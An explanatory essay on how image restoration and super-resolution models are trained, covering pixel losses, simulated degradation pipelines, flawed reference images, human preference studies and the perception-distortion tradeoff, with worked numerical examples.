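# How the training objectives of image restoration and generation models diverge from human preferences, and the artifacts, hallucinations and harmful images that result

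## How restoration and image-generation models are trained, and what is claimed to go wrong

Image restoration recovers a clean image from a degraded one, such as a photograph that is blurred, noisy, heavily compressed or too small. Super-resolution is the branch of restoration that enlarges a low-resolution image and fills in the missing detail, as in a phone camera's digital zoom. Text-to-image models generate a picture from a written description, such as "a lighthouse at dusk", with no original to recover. The two fields use many of the same techniques, and since about 2023 many restoration models have been text-to-image models with an added component.

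Image restoration and image generation models both learn by reducing a number called the loss. Several research groups now argue that a lower loss often does not mean a picture that people prefer.

### Learning from pairs

A restoration model usually learns from training pairs, each consisting of a low-quality image and the high-quality image the model should return, called the reference image or "ground truth". This training is supervised, meaning that every input comes with its correct answer. Researchers seldom have both a good and a bad photograph of the same scene, so they mostly take good photographs and damage them with software. Yu, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Up to Excellence*, did this with 20 million high-resolution images to train SUPIR, a large restoration model.

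The number to be reduced is the loss. A loss function takes the model's output and the correct answer and returns a measure of how far apart they are. The simplest common choice is the mean squared error:

$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert f_\theta(y_i) - x_i \rVert^2$$

Here $y_i$ is a degraded image, $x_i$ its reference, and $f_\theta(y_i)$ the image that the network produces with its current parameters $\theta$. The double bars stand for the sum of the squared pixel-by-pixel differences between the two images. In each round of training, the computer runs a batch of degraded images through the network, calculates the loss, and changes each parameter slightly in the direction that would lower it. People chose the photographs and the formula, but nobody looks at the outputs during this loop, so the formula alone determines which of two possible outputs counts as better.

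*SR-Prominence* (2026), a study of visible defects in super-resolution, notes that many high-resolution images may be acceptable for the same low-resolution input. Each training pair, however, includes only one of them as the correct answer. A model that can't tell which one is correct minimizes its expected squared error by predicting an average of the candidates. *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff* (Blau and Michaeli, 2017) explains why such averages are blurred.

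### Adversarial networks and diffusion models

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, counters blur by training two networks against each other. The generator produces images, and the discriminator learns to tell them apart from real photographs. The generator's loss falls whenever the discriminator classifies its output as a photograph, so training discourages blur, which makes generated images easier to detect. The discriminator learns only which images came from the dataset. In Blau and Michaeli's terms, the adversarial loss reduces a distance between the distributions of generated and training images, and that distance does not measure which images people like.

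Diffusion models produce sharp images in a different way. During training, software adds random noise to a photograph, ranging from a trace to enough to hide it almost completely, and the network learns to estimate the original. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at each of many steps. A text-to-image diffusion model also receives a caption at every step, which guides the result. The same caption with different starting noise gives a different picture.

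The captions come largely from the web. *Lens* (2026) trains a text-to-image model on about 800 million filtered images. It describes alt-text, the descriptions that web pages attach to images, as often short and lacking in detail, and sometimes wrong, so it uses longer, detailed captions. *Wan-Image* (2026), from Alibaba's Wan Team, mixes raw web text with captions that a language model writes. Its training starts with very large, loosely filtered data, moves to a smaller set strictly filtered for aesthetics and clarity, and ends with reinforcement learning from human feedback. In the usual form of this last method, people compare outputs, a separate network (a reward model) learns to predict their verdicts, and further training pushes the image model towards outputs that the reward model scores highly. People's opinions of the model's own pictures therefore influence its training, unlike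 in the pair-based loop above.

### Restoration with a borrowed image generator

Text-to-image models learn how things such as fur, brickwork and eyelashes usually look. This knowledge is called a generative prior, and restoration researchers want to use it. *Exploiting Diffusion Prior for Real-World Image Super-Resolution* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2023) describes one of the simpler methods. The method freezes the parameters of Stable Diffusion, a widely used text-to-image model, and attaches a small encoder. The encoder takes the low-resolution photograph as input and, at each noise-removal step, scales and shifts the signals inside the frozen model. Training changes only the encoder and the layers that connect it to the model. The encoder's guidance is stronger in the early steps, when the main content of the picture forms, and weaker later, when the model fills in texture from its prior.

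The result looked good but often deviated from the reference, because the process starts from random noise. Wang and colleagues therefore added a coefficient between 0 and 1 that lets users trade realism against fidelity.

SUPIR works on the same principle at a larger scale. It uses SDXL, a text-to-image model with 2.6 billion parameters, guided by a caption that a 13-billion-parameter language model generates from the damaged photograph. Errors in the caption can end up in the restored picture. *Hallucination Score* (2025), by researchers at the University of Waterloo and Samsung, notes that wrong cues taken from a low-resolution image may cause invented content in the output. Yu and colleagues, who developed SUPIR, call a powerful prior a "double-edged sword". To limit its influence, they pull each step of the generation back towards the input. When the pull was too weak, the model produced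 texture that the input did not contain, especially in flat areas, but setting it too strong brought back the blur. Twenty people compared SUPIR with rival models and chose the results of highest quality, but only after training was over.

### The claim about missing human feedback

Cai, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *DSPO* that restoration models learn from pairs of low- and high-quality images without human feedback, so their training may diverge from what people prefer. This may in turn lead to artifacts, hallucinations and harmful content. The claim is cautious and serves to motivate a new method, which trains a super-resolution model on people's choices between outputs. The argument combines several claims, each of which could be true even if the next is false.

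The claim that no person judges the outputs during training describes the models of Wang and of Yu well, but it fits some newer models less well. *Bridging Information Asymmetry* (2026), a paper on face restoration, lists several newer methods that train on preferences or rewards, including DiffusionReward, IRPO and RealSR-R1. *GDPO-SR* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends reinforcement learning to super-resolution models that work in a single step. The Wan Team's image refiner, which sharpens generated pictures up to 4K resolution, learns from artificially degraded images in the classic way and then goes through reinforcement learning for visual quality. However, *RefReward-SR* (Song, Quan and colleagues, 2026) still describes human feedback as limited in super-resolution compared with text-to-image work. Rewards also need not come from people. The method in *DP²O-SR*, for example, optimises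 for "perceptual preferences" without human annotation.

A training objective can match human preferences even if no person judges the outputs. If people wanted only the original photograph back, a loss that measures distance from the original would serve them perfectly well. Showing that the objective departs from preference therefore requires comparing what it rewards with what people choose. Song and colleagues, like Cai and colleagues, assert that fitting the reference does not necessarily match human judgement. They explain part of the mismatch by noting that reference photographs sometimes have defects, which a model learns to reproduce when it fits them closely.

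The argument is currently weakest in its step from a misaligned objective to actual damage. Artifacts and hallucinations plainly occur in models trained without human feedback, but the claim requires that they occur *because* of its absence, so that adding feedback and changing nothing else would make them rarer. An obvious rival explanation is that a tiny blurred face lacks the information needed to restore it, with or without human feedback. Cai and colleagues do not measure harmful content. They evaluate their model by how often people preferred its outputs and by eight automatic quality scores, neither of which would detect a sexualised image or a false identification.

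### Artifacts, hallucinations and harmful content

The claim also groups together failures that have different causes and need different tests. An artifact is a visible defect that a real photograph would not show. For example, sharpening a photo of a house too much creates a pale halo along the roofline, which anyone can spot from the output alone.

A hallucination is generated detail that the input does not support or that is wrong about the scene. For example, a phone zooms in on a distant shop sign and produces crisp letters that spell a different word, and a viewer who has never been to that street has no reason to doubt them. *Hallucination Score* gives a definition in two parts. Content that could not plausibly have produced the low-resolution input is always a hallucination. Content that only differs from the reference is a hallucination to the degree that a person would recognise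 it as anomalous, so feathers in place of stone count heavily, while a slightly different grain in the stone hardly counts. Blur is excluded because it lowers image quality but does not add false detail. *VHA* (2026), which proposes an automatic test for hallucination, instead defines it by comparison with the reference, and includes both unsupported additions and details that have changed or gone missing. The definitions differ on small, believable errors, which matter little in a patch of gravel but a great deal in a number plate.

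Harmful content is output that injures someone or is unlawful or degrading. For example, an office worker might ask an image generator for a portrait of a woman at her desk, for a staff newsletter, and receive a sexualised picture. The picture may be anatomically flawless, and so contain no artifact, and it can't misrepresent an original scene because there wasn't one. It is harmful because of what it shows, but in other cases the harm depends on how an image is used. The misspelt shop sign is a nuisance in a photo album but could be a serious matter in an insurance dispute.

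### Fidelity, realism and preference

"Quality" is also ambiguous as a goal for a model, because it can mean either fidelity or realism. Fidelity is agreement with the scene that the camera recorded, and researchers usually measure it as distortion, the average difference between the output and the reference. Realism is resemblance to natural images in general. Blau and Michaeli call this perceptual quality and define it over all of a model's outputs together, without comparing any output to its original. In their extreme example, a "restoration" program that ignored its input and returned random natural photographs would have perfect perceptual quality by their definition, but very large distortion.

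Human preference is a third quantity, which the other two don't determine. In *Bridging the Perception Gap in Image Super-Resolution Evaluation*, Su, Rocafort and colleagues (2025) showed people pairs of images of the same content and asked which had the better perceptual quality. They included the reference photographs among the candidates and found cases in which a model's output looked better than the reference, so a model that reproduced the reference exactly would lose those comparisons.

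Measured preferences depend on what raters are asked and what they can see. The twenty participants in the SUPIR study had to pick the highest-quality result, a question that puts little emphasis on whether the detail is accurate. Raters in *SR-Prominence* see the low-resolution input beside the output but never the reference, on the grounds that no reference exists in practical use. Raters in *Super-Resolution in The Right Latent Space* (2026) see both the input and the reference, and must consider both whether the restoration matches the real scene and whether it looks sharp and natural. *OracleZoom* (2026) puts the most emphasis on fidelity. It uses AI models as judges and instructs them to assess consistency with the real photograph and "not which image looks nicer".

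Cai and colleagues showed their ten annotators the low-quality input and asked which image they preferred. Annotators can then reject a restored face that contradicts the input, but they will not catch one that is consistent with the blurry input and belongs to someone else.

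## What the training pairs contain and leave out

Before collecting any human preferences, Cai and colleagues trained their DSPO models on 84,991 pairs, each containing a low-quality image and a reference image. They made the low-quality images with the procedure from *Real-ESRGAN* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2021). The procedure's settings determine which kinds of damage a model learns to undo, and the reference images determine what it learns to produce.

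### Simulated damage

The simplest way to make a low-quality image is bicubic downsampling, which shrinks a photograph by computing each new pixel as a weighted average of the old pixels around it. Most early super-resolution research relied on it. But real photographs also suffer from lens blur, sensor noise and compression, so later work added a step for each:

$$y = \left[(x \circledast k)\downarrow_r + \, n\right]_{\text{JPEG}}$$

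Here $x$ is the reference and $y$ the damaged copy. The blur kernel $k$ is a small grid of weights, and $\circledast$ uses them to replace each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings. The arrow means shrinking by a factor $r$, and $n$ is random noise. The outer brackets are JPEG compression, which splits an image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and stores each block approximately.

Real-ESRGAN runs this sequence twice because a photograph from the web has often been degraded more than once. For example, a phone's camera might blur and compress a photograph, and a social network might compress it again after the owner edits and uploads it. The program draws the strength of each step at random from fixed ranges. The article omits the resizing ranges, but they are in the released settings file, *train_realesrnet_x4plus.yml*, on Hugging Face.

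| Step | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Blur (standard deviation of the kernel, in pixels) | 0.2 to 3 | 0.2 to 1.5, skipped 20% of the time |
| Resizing | 0.15 to 1.5 times the reference's size | 0.3 to 1.2 times the final size |
| Gaussian noise (standard deviation, on a brightness scale of 0 to 255) | 1 to 30 | 1 to 25 |
| Poisson noise (scale) | 0.05 to 3 | 0.05 to 2.5 |
| JPEG quality (lower means heavier compression) | 30 to 95 | 30 to 95 |

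Half of the time the noise is Gaussian, with the same strength everywhere. Otherwise it is Poisson noise, which grows with brightness, as the noise in a camera's sensor does. Finally, the program shrinks the image to a quarter of the reference's width and height, so a reference patch of 256 by 256 pixels becomes an input of 64 by 64. 80% of the time it also applies a filter that imitates ringing, the ghostly bands that over-sharpening leaves beside edges. These last steps come just before or just after the second JPEG compression. According to a comment in the code of BasicSR, the library that contains the program, other orders produced twisted lines.

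Wang, Xie and colleagues chose two rounds because two worked well in practice. They acknowledge that the procedure does not cover all the damage in real photographs.

### Pairs from a camera

The alternative is to photograph the same scene at different focal lengths. Cai, Zeng and colleagues (2019), in *Toward Real-World Single Image Super-Resolution*, put a camera on a tripod and took each scene at 105, 50, 35 and 28 mm. The size of a distant object on the sensor is roughly proportional to the focal length, so objects in the last three pictures are about two, three and four times smaller than in the first. The 105 mm picture became the reference and the other three became the inputs. Zooming also changes the exposure and distortion and shifts the optical centre, so they kept only the middle of each picture and aligned the versions pixel by pixel with software. Their dataset, RealSR, contains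 595 pairs from two cameras. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Component Divide-and-Conquer for Real-World Image Super-Resolution*, built a larger dataset, DRealSR, the same way with five cameras.

Camera pairs contain real blur and noise, but both teams avoided moving objects, which makes it hard to include people or traffic. The pictures also come straight from good cameras, so they lack the repeated compression that Real-ESRGAN simulates. *D2C-SR* (2021), another super-resolution study, found that some DRealSR pairs don't line up because of depth of field, the range of distances that a lens keeps in focus. Wei and colleagues warn that misaligned pairs can make a model's output severely blurry.

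### When real damage differs from training damage

To measure the effect of mismatched training inputs, Wei and colleagues trained their network, CDC, twice on the same DRealSR reference images, once with inputs made by bicubic downsampling and once with inputs from the camera. They scored the results with PSNR (peak signal-to-noise ratio), which expresses mean squared error in decibels. A higher PSNR is better, and a gain of 10 dB means a tenth of the error.

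The model trained on bicubic inputs scored 41.78 dB when the test inputs were also bicubic, but only 30.63 dB on the camera's inputs. Enlarging the same pictures with bicubic resizing, without a neural network, scored 30.56 dB. Training on the camera's inputs raised the result to 32.42 dB.

Camera pairs can also fail to match the photographs a model later receives. After training on RealSR's two cameras, CDC scored 30.41 dB when enlarging DRealSR's pictures fourfold, slightly below the resizing formula. But it beat the formula on LPIPS, which compares images using features extracted by a neural network. Cai, Zeng and colleagues, however, had reported that models trained on RealSR also worked well on pictures from a Sony camera and from mobile phones.

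In bicubic pairs, almost every speck in the input corresponds to something in the reference, so a model can lower its loss by turning faint specks into crisp detail. Given a photograph taken in a dim restaurant, the same model sharpens the sensor noise into a gritty texture. It can also turn the borders of JPEG blocks into lines. The PSNR figures don't show these artifacts. Wang, Xie and colleagues show examples of models trained on a single round of simulated damage that amplified noise or added ringing to real photographs.

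They also tested the effect of the pairs by changing the simulated damage while keeping the network the same. The model removed halos already present around text and lines when its training data included the ringing filter, and exaggerated them when it didn't. In this test the model learned from pixel differences alone, but it started from the weights of ESRGAN, an older network whose adversarial training may have contributed to the halos. The evidence is a few pictures that the researchers selected, but it isolates the effect of the pairs better than a comparison between two unrelated models would. The finished Real-ESRGAN still sometimes amplified kinds of damage that its training had not included.

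Simulating harsher damage can make results worse. Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Human Guided Ground-truth Generation for Realistic Image Super-resolution*, consider Real-ESRGAN's original damage settings too strong for practical use. They kept the simulated damage mild when training networks to touch up photographs that were already good, because networks trained on heavy damage can over-enhance such photographs and create many artifacts.

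Missing human feedback doesn't explain these artifacts well. They could occur even if the loss measured people's preferences perfectly, because the training pairs don't include the damage the model later has to repair. Better pairs also reduce the artifacts without anyone rating an output. Feedback could still help if people rated restorations of real photographs, but the DSPO annotators rated restorations of 500 images from the training dataset, whose damage presumably also came from the Real-ESRGAN procedure.

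### References that people would not choose

Even when the damage is realistic, the reference may be a poor target, since many photographs in the standard datasets are noisy or slightly soft. Wang, Xie and colleagues trained a version of Real-ESRGAN on references sharpened with a standard filter. This gave crisper results than training on the originals, and fewer halos than sharpening the outputs afterwards.

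Chen, Liang and colleagues asked people to choose the references instead. They trained four enhancement networks, applied them to 1,600 high-resolution photographs, and cut the results into 20,193 groups of highly textured patches, each with an original patch and its four enhanced versions. Three volunteers from a pool of sixty labelled each enhanced patch as better than the original, similar or worse. By majority vote, 79% of the enhanced patches were better, 18% similar and 3% worse. In more than half of the groups, all four versions beat the original.

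The low-resolution inputs still came from the original photographs, but the target was now one of the better-rated versions, picked at random each time. The researchers retrained four existing super-resolution models on these pairs, and twelve new volunteers compared the results with those of the same models trained on a standard dataset. For each model, more than 80% preferred the retrained version. PSNR fell by 0.4 to 0.8 dB, even though the test references were also enhanced patches that volunteers had approved.

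It is less clear how much of the improvement came from the volunteers' labels. The new dataset excluded featureless patches, and the enhanced patches were better than the originals most of the time, so training on all of them without labels might have worked nearly as well. Human judgement contributed most clearly through the 3% of patches rated worse. In a further experiment, the researchers added a term to the loss that pushed the output away from these rejected patches at the pixels where the flaws seemed to be. Models trained only on the approved patches had left some false detail, for instance in the windows of a building, and the extra term suppressed part of it.

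Human judgements had therefore entered super-resolution training two years before DSPO, through the references rather than through ratings of the trained model's outputs. These judgements did not guard against false detail in general, because the researchers had briefly trained the volunteers to attend to sharpness, noise, detail and artifacts, and to disregard the content of the image. Volunteers could rate a patch with crisp but invented brickwork as an improvement, and a model trained on that patch would learn to produce false detail.

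Imperfect references also distort testing, because many automatic scores treat the reference as the best possible result. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) dropped that assumption in *Toward Generalized Image Quality Assessment*. They used a diffusion model to produce about 180,000 altered versions of photographs, varying the settings so that some versions were better than the original and others worse. A panel of 240 people compared the versions with their references and judged 42% better and 43% worse. These shares depend on the chosen settings, so they don't indicate how often people would prefer an output to its reference in ordinary use. Where people preferred the altered version, PSNR matched their judgment only 18% of the time, and LPIPS 24%.

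The researchers' own score, A-FINE, combines a comparison with the reference and a judgement of the image by itself:

$$D(x,\hat{x}) = F(x,\hat{x}) + \lambda\, N(\hat{x}), \qquad \lambda = \exp\!\big(k\,[N(x) - N(\hat{x})]\big)$$

Here $x$ is the reference and $\hat{x}$ the image under test. $F$ measures how much the two differ in structure and texture, $N$ measures how unnatural an image looks, and lower values are better for both. If the reference looks much more natural than the test image, the weight $\lambda$ shrinks towards zero and the score depends mostly on the comparison with the reference. If the test image looks more natural, $\lambda$ grows and the score depends mostly on naturalness. The constant $k$, learned from human ratings, controls how quickly $\lambda$ changes. With $k = 1$, $\lambda$ is 0.14 when the reference's $N$ is 2 points better and 7.4 when the test image's $N$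 is 2 points better.

On a new set of images that included the outputs of ten super-resolution models, A-FINE matched people's choices in 82% of pairs, compared with 35% for PSNR and 78% for the best rival after it was retrained on the same data as A-FINE. Su and colleagues tested A-FINE on other images and found only moderate rank correlations with human ratings, between 0.45 and 0.58.

A-FINE corrects for flawed references by giving relatively less weight to fidelity whenever an output looks more natural than its reference. This is reasonable if the reference is merely noisy. But a restored street scene can look cleaner than the original photograph and still contain a wrong word on a shop sign, and the lower weight on fidelity makes the score less sensitive to that error.

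### One correct answer among many

A training pair shows a model one correct image, but does not indicate which details in it matter to people. A low-resolution photograph of a lawn is compatible with many arrangements of blades of grass, and hardly anyone would mind which one a model produced, yet a pixel loss penalises every arrangement except the one in the reference. If a shop sign in the reference reads BANK, a restoration that reads BARK is wrong and many people would mind, but nothing in the pair marks that letter as more important than the position of a blade of grass.

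Suppose that grass fills half of a 256 by 256 pixel patch, and that the restored grass differs from the reference by 20 brightness levels at every pixel. The squared error from the grass is then $32{,}768 \times 20^2$, or about 13 million. Replacing the N with an R might change 60 pixels by 150 levels each, which adds $60 \times 150^2$, or about 1.4 million. The harmless change in the grass therefore adds almost ten times as much squared error as the wrong word.

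Researchers can give some regions more weight than others. Wei and colleagues observed that flat areas and edges dominate a pixel loss because they fill most of a typical image. They multiplied the error at each pixel by a factor that grows with the difference between how sharply brightness changes there in the output and in the reference. This raised PSNR by 0.10 to 0.30 dB, depending on the network. However, the factor favours regions that are hard to restore, regardless of their importance to viewers. Fine grass, which is as hard to restore as small lettering, therefore gets as much weight.

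Training on several references for each input ties a model less closely to one exact grass texture. In the dataset of Chen, Liang and colleagues, inputs with at least one approved reference had more than three on average. But each input's references are all enhanced versions of the same photograph, so they cover only a small part of the range of plausible grass textures.

Human ratings could in principle supply the missing information about the sign, but only if raters notice the error and treat it as important. The volunteers who chose the references had learned to disregard content. Those who compared images for A-FINE took about 3.4 seconds per pair, which is hardly enough time to check the lettering in a busy street scene. In *DSPO*, Cai and colleagues give an example of two restorations of the same photograph. The one that won on overall appearance was sharper, but it contained a local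 hallucination in an area where the other restoration was better.

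## Why pixel losses favour blurred averages

A two-pixel example shows what a pixel loss rewards when several originals fit the same input.

Suppose every scene is a stripe of two pixels, one black (brightness 0) and one white (brightness 1). Half the time the stripe is (0, 1), with black on the left, and half the time it is (1, 0). The input is a single pixel with the mean brightness of the two. That mean is always 0.5, so the input contains no information about the order.

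A restoration program that guesses a stripe would be right half the time, with no error, and off by 1 at each pixel the other half, so its expected squared error is 0.5 per pixel. A program that returns grey, (0.5, 0.5), would always be off by 0.5 at each pixel, which gives a squared error of 0.25 per pixel. Grey therefore has half the expected error of a guessed stripe, even though it never occurs in this scene.

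### Squared error and the average image

The same thing happens with any number of pixels and candidates. Let $X$ be the unknown clean image, $y$ the input and $z$ the model's output. Let $m = \mathbb{E}[X \mid y]$ be the average of all clean images consistent with the input, with more probable images counting for more. Statisticians call $m$ the posterior mean. Writing $X - z$ as $(X - m) + (m - z)$ and expanding the square gives

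$$\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert X-z\rVert^2 \mid y\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\lVert X-m\rVert^2 \mid y\big] + 2\,(m-z)\cdot\mathbb{E}[X-m \mid y] + \lVert m-z\rVert^2$$

The middle term is zero because deviations from an average cancel out. The first term is the spread of the candidates, which does not depend on the output. The last term is smallest, at zero, when $z = m$, so the average image minimises the expected squared error.

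Lehtinen, Munkberg and colleagues (2018) point out in *Noise2Noise* that a flexible enough network can solve this problem separately for each input, so the trained model has the same property. They note that in super-resolution, the candidate images have edges in slightly different positions. For example, averaging many images of a brick wall, each with the mortar lines shifted by a pixel or two, blurs the lines into soft grey bands.

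Their main experiment is also good evidence that real networks come close to this average. They trained a denoising network on pairs of images in which the target also contained random noise, which no network could predict from the input. A network that learned the average of its targets would produce clean images, because the noise averages to zero, whereas one that learned to imitate individual targets would produce noise. On three standard test sets, the network averaged 31.61 dB, against 31.63 dB for the same network trained on clean targets.

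These figures are PSNRs. With MSE for the mean squared error, the formula is

$$\text{PSNR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{\text{MAX}^2}{\text{MSE}}$$

MAX is the largest possible brightness, which is 1 for the stripes and 255 for ordinary image files. Grey has a PSNR of $10\log_{10}(1/0.25)$, or 6.0 dB. Guessing a stripe has a PSNR of 3.0 dB when calculated from the average error, although a single guess has infinite PSNR if it is right and 0 dB if it is wrong. A benchmark that ranks programs by PSNR calculated this way puts grey 3 dB ahead, a wider margin than Wei and colleagues gained by training on real camera inputs.

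### Absolute error and the median

A common alternative is the absolute error, which adds up the sizes of the differences without squaring them. *Noise2Noise Revisited* (2026) describes its practical advantage over squared error in restoration networks as well documented. If the output at one pixel is raised slightly, the error grows for every candidate darker than the output and shrinks by the same amount for every brighter one. The expected error therefore falls as long as more than half of the probability lies above the output, so the best value is the median.

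In the stripes example, each pixel is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so every brightness from 0 to 1 is a median. The expected absolute error is 0.5 per pixel for grey, for either stripe, and even for two white pixels, which contradict the input. Absolute error therefore neither encourages nor discourages blurring here. If the stripe were (0, 1) 60% of the time, absolute error would be lowest for exactly that stripe, whereas squared error would be lowest for the faint gradient (0.4, 0.6).

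With more candidates, minimising absolute error can erase detail instead of blurring it. Suppose a white line one pixel wide on a black background is equally likely to be in any of three positions. Each pixel is then black in at least two of the three candidates, so the median image is entirely black and the line disappears, whereas squared error would leave a grey smear. Switching from squared to absolute error may also make little difference. According to *Noise2Noise Revisited*, the mean also minimises absolute error when the candidates are spread symmetrically, and nearly does so when they are close together.

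The choice between squared and absolute error matters more when the plausible values for a pixel are skewed. Lehtinen and colleagues trained a network to remove random text printed over photographs, again using only damaged images. With squared error, the results drifted towards medium grey, the average colour of the text. With absolute error, the network recovered the photograph, because most pixels kept their original colour more often than not.

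### Other ways of comparing an output with its reference

A program could avoid averaging by returning the single most probable image. Blau and Michaeli tried this on noisy images made from 54,000 handwritten digits and 5,400 blank squares. One in 11 of the original images was blank, while each particular digit image was one in 59,400. Under heavy noise, many digit images fit the input about equally well, and each was far less probable than a blank. As the noise grew, the most probable answer was therefore more often a blank square. The outputs were sharp, but together they did not resemble the original mix of digits.

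They also proved that no measure of distortion solves the problem in general. If the damage loses information and each input has one best output, an arbitrarily small change in the mix of images can make the best outputs differ statistically from natural ones. If several programs tie for the lowest distortion, as they do for the stripes under absolute error, at least one of them produces unnatural outputs. The proof also covers what researchers often call perceptual losses, which compare images using the features of a neural network.

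### The perception-distortion function

Blau and Michaeli then asked how natural a program's outputs can look for a given level of distortion:

$$P(D) = \min_{p_{\hat{X}\mid Y}} d(p_X, p_{\hat{X}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[\Delta(X,\hat{X})] \le D$$

$p_X$ is the distribution of natural images, $p_{\hat{X}}$ is the distribution of the program's outputs, and $d$ measures how far apart they are. $\Delta$ is any measure of the difference between an output and its original. The minimum is taken over every possible way of turning inputs into outputs that keeps the average distortion at or below $D$. $P(D)$ is therefore the value of $d$ for the program, among those within that limit, whose outputs are hardest to distinguish from natural images.

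Later work often swaps the two quantities and writes $D(P)$ for the lowest distortion possible when the distance from natural images is at most $P$. Neither function can rise as its limit loosens, because any program that satisfies a strict limit also satisfies a looser one. The best result under the looser limit is therefore at least as good.

This doesn't yet prove a conflict, because a curve that never rises could be flat. The conflict arises because the program with the lowest distortion usually produces unnatural outputs, such as grey where the originals have stripes. If the input determined the original exactly, one program could achieve zero distortion and perfectly natural outputs.

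The curve is also convex for most common distances $d$. If a weighted coin toss decides which of two programs restores each image, the average distortion is the weighted average of theirs, and the distance from natural images is at most the weighted average of theirs. The best possible program does at least as well as this mixture, so the curve never rises above a straight line between two of its points. It is steepest where distortion is lowest, so a model already close to the minimum error must give up a lot of naturalness to reduce its error a little further.

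Blau and Michaeli compared sixteen super-resolution models on fourfold enlargement, using six measures of distortion and NIQE, an automatic score of how far an image departs from the statistics of natural scenes. No model did very well on both NIQE and any of the distortion measures, and among the best models, those that did better on one did worse on the other. These results are consistent with the theorem but don't measure the curve itself, because NIQE is only a proxy for the distance $d$.

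### Perfect naturalness costs at most twice the error

A program can match natural images perfectly by picking one of the candidates at random, each with the probability it has given the input. This is known as posterior sampling. The true image $X$ and the pick $\hat{X}$ are then two independent draws from the same set of candidates, and each deviates from the average $m$ by the same expected amount:

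$$\mathbb{E}\lVert X-\hat{X}\rVert^2 = \mathbb{E}\lVert X-m\rVert^2 + \mathbb{E}\lVert \hat{X}-m\rVert^2 = 2D^*$$

$D^*$ is the smallest possible squared error, which the average image achieves. Perfect perceptual quality, in Blau and Michaeli's sense, is therefore always possible with at most twice that error, which lowers PSNR by at most about 3 dB. For the stripes, the minimum error is 0.25 per pixel, and the error at perfect perceptual quality is 0.5. *An Overview of Rate-Distortion-Perception Theory* (2026) reports the same factor of two for image compression.

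A factor of two sounds mild, but the random stripe is back to front half of the time.

The error added by making the output realistic is often smaller. Freirich, Michaeli and Meir (2021), in *A Theory of the Distortion-Perception Tradeoff in Wasserstein Space*, found that posterior sampling is the best option when the image splits into a part that the input determines exactly and a part about which it contains no information. The stripes are such a case because the input fixes their total brightness but gives no information about their order. In most real photographs, the input gives some information about the details it does not fully determine.

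Making estimates look natural can add little error, as a single noisy pixel illustrates. Suppose its true brightness follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and the camera adds noise of the same variance. The lowest-error estimate multiplies the reading by 0.5. Its squared error is 0.5, but the estimates cluster too closely around zero. Multiplying by 0.71 instead restores the natural spread and raises the error only to 0.59, an increase of 0.7 dB.

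### The shape of the curve

Freirich and colleagues worked out the whole curve for squared error when $d$ is the Wasserstein-2 distance. To calculate this distance, pair every output with a natural image so that the average squared difference within pairs is as small as possible, then take the square root of that average. The result is

$$D(P) = D^* + \big(\max(P^*-P,\,0)\big)^2$$

where $P^*$ is the distance between the average images and natural ones. The derivation uses the split from earlier: any program's error is $D^*$ plus the average squared difference between its outputs and the average images. The cheapest way to come within $P$ of natural images is to start from the average images, move straight towards natural ones, and stop after a distance of $P^* - P$.

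The formula sums the error over pixels, so $D^*$ is 0.5 for the two stripes. Grey differs from either stripe by 0.5 at both pixels, so $P^*$ is $\sqrt{0.25+0.25}$, or 0.71. At $P = 0$ the formula gives $0.5 + 0.5 = 1$, or 0.5 per pixel, which is the error of a randomly chosen stripe.

The best outputs between the two ends are weighted averages of the outputs at the ends. Halfway between grey and the stripe (0, 1) is (0.25, 0.75), a washed-out stripe. If the true stripe is (0, 1), each pixel is off by 0.25 and the squared errors add up to 0.125. If the true stripe is (1, 0), each pixel is off by 0.75 and the squared errors add up to 1.125. The average is 0.625. The formula gives the same result, since $P$ is now half of 0.71 and $0.5 + 0.354^2 = 0.625$. Compared with grey, the washed-out stripe is half as far from natural images, and it adds only a quarter of the error that the full stripe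 would add.

| Output | Squared error per pixel | PSNR | Wasserstein-2 distance from real stripes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey, (0.5, 0.5) | 0.25 | 6.0 dB | 0.71 |
| (0.25, 0.75) or (0.75, 0.25), at random | 0.31 | 5.1 dB | 0.35 |
| (0, 1) or (1, 0), at random | 0.50 | 3.0 dB | 0 |
| Always (0, 1) | 0.50 | 3.0 dB | 1.00 |

### Naturalness and preference

These results support part of the claim by Cai and colleagues. A model that minimises pixel error produces images that differ systematically from photographs, and a bigger network or longer training only brings its output closer to the blurred average. But "perception" in the theorem is a distance between two collections of images and does not include human preferences.

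The link to people runs through an idealised test. An observer sees either a natural image or a program's output, with equal chance, and has to identify which it is. The best possible success rate is

$$p_{\text{success}} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d_{\text{TV}}(p_X, p_{\hat{X}})$$

where $d_{\text{TV}}$, the total variation distance, runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with nothing in common. Reaching this rate requires perfect knowledge of both distributions. *What makes an image realistic?* (2024) describes a distance of zero as the standard of an ideal observer with an endless stream of examples. Human observers, as *Lossy Compression, Realism, and Coordination* (2026) points out, judge one image at a time, whereas realism in this sense is a property of the whole collection.

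The program in the last row of the table always returns (0, 1), a flawless stripe, so a person looking at any one of its outputs would find nothing wrong. Yet its Wasserstein distance is larger than that of grey, because it never produces the other stripe. Its total variation distance is smaller than that of grey, because the ideal observer would identify grey every time but the fixed stripe only 75% of the time. Blau and Michaeli leave open which distance best matches human perception.

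People may also prefer images that are less natural. If a model always produced the enhanced patches that volunteers preferred in the study by Chen, Liang and colleagues, its output would please them but move away from the distribution of the original photographs.

People who agree about what looks natural can still want different points on the curve. Suppose a viewer gives a correct stripe a value of 1, a reversed stripe 0, and grey some value $g$ in between. A random stripe is worth 0.5 to her on average, so she should prefer it to grey if $g$ is below 0.5 and prefer grey if $g$ is above 0.5. Someone reading a number plate might set $g$ close to 1, since a reversed stroke would mislead him. Someone enlarging a holiday photograph would not notice the reversal and would accept either stripe.

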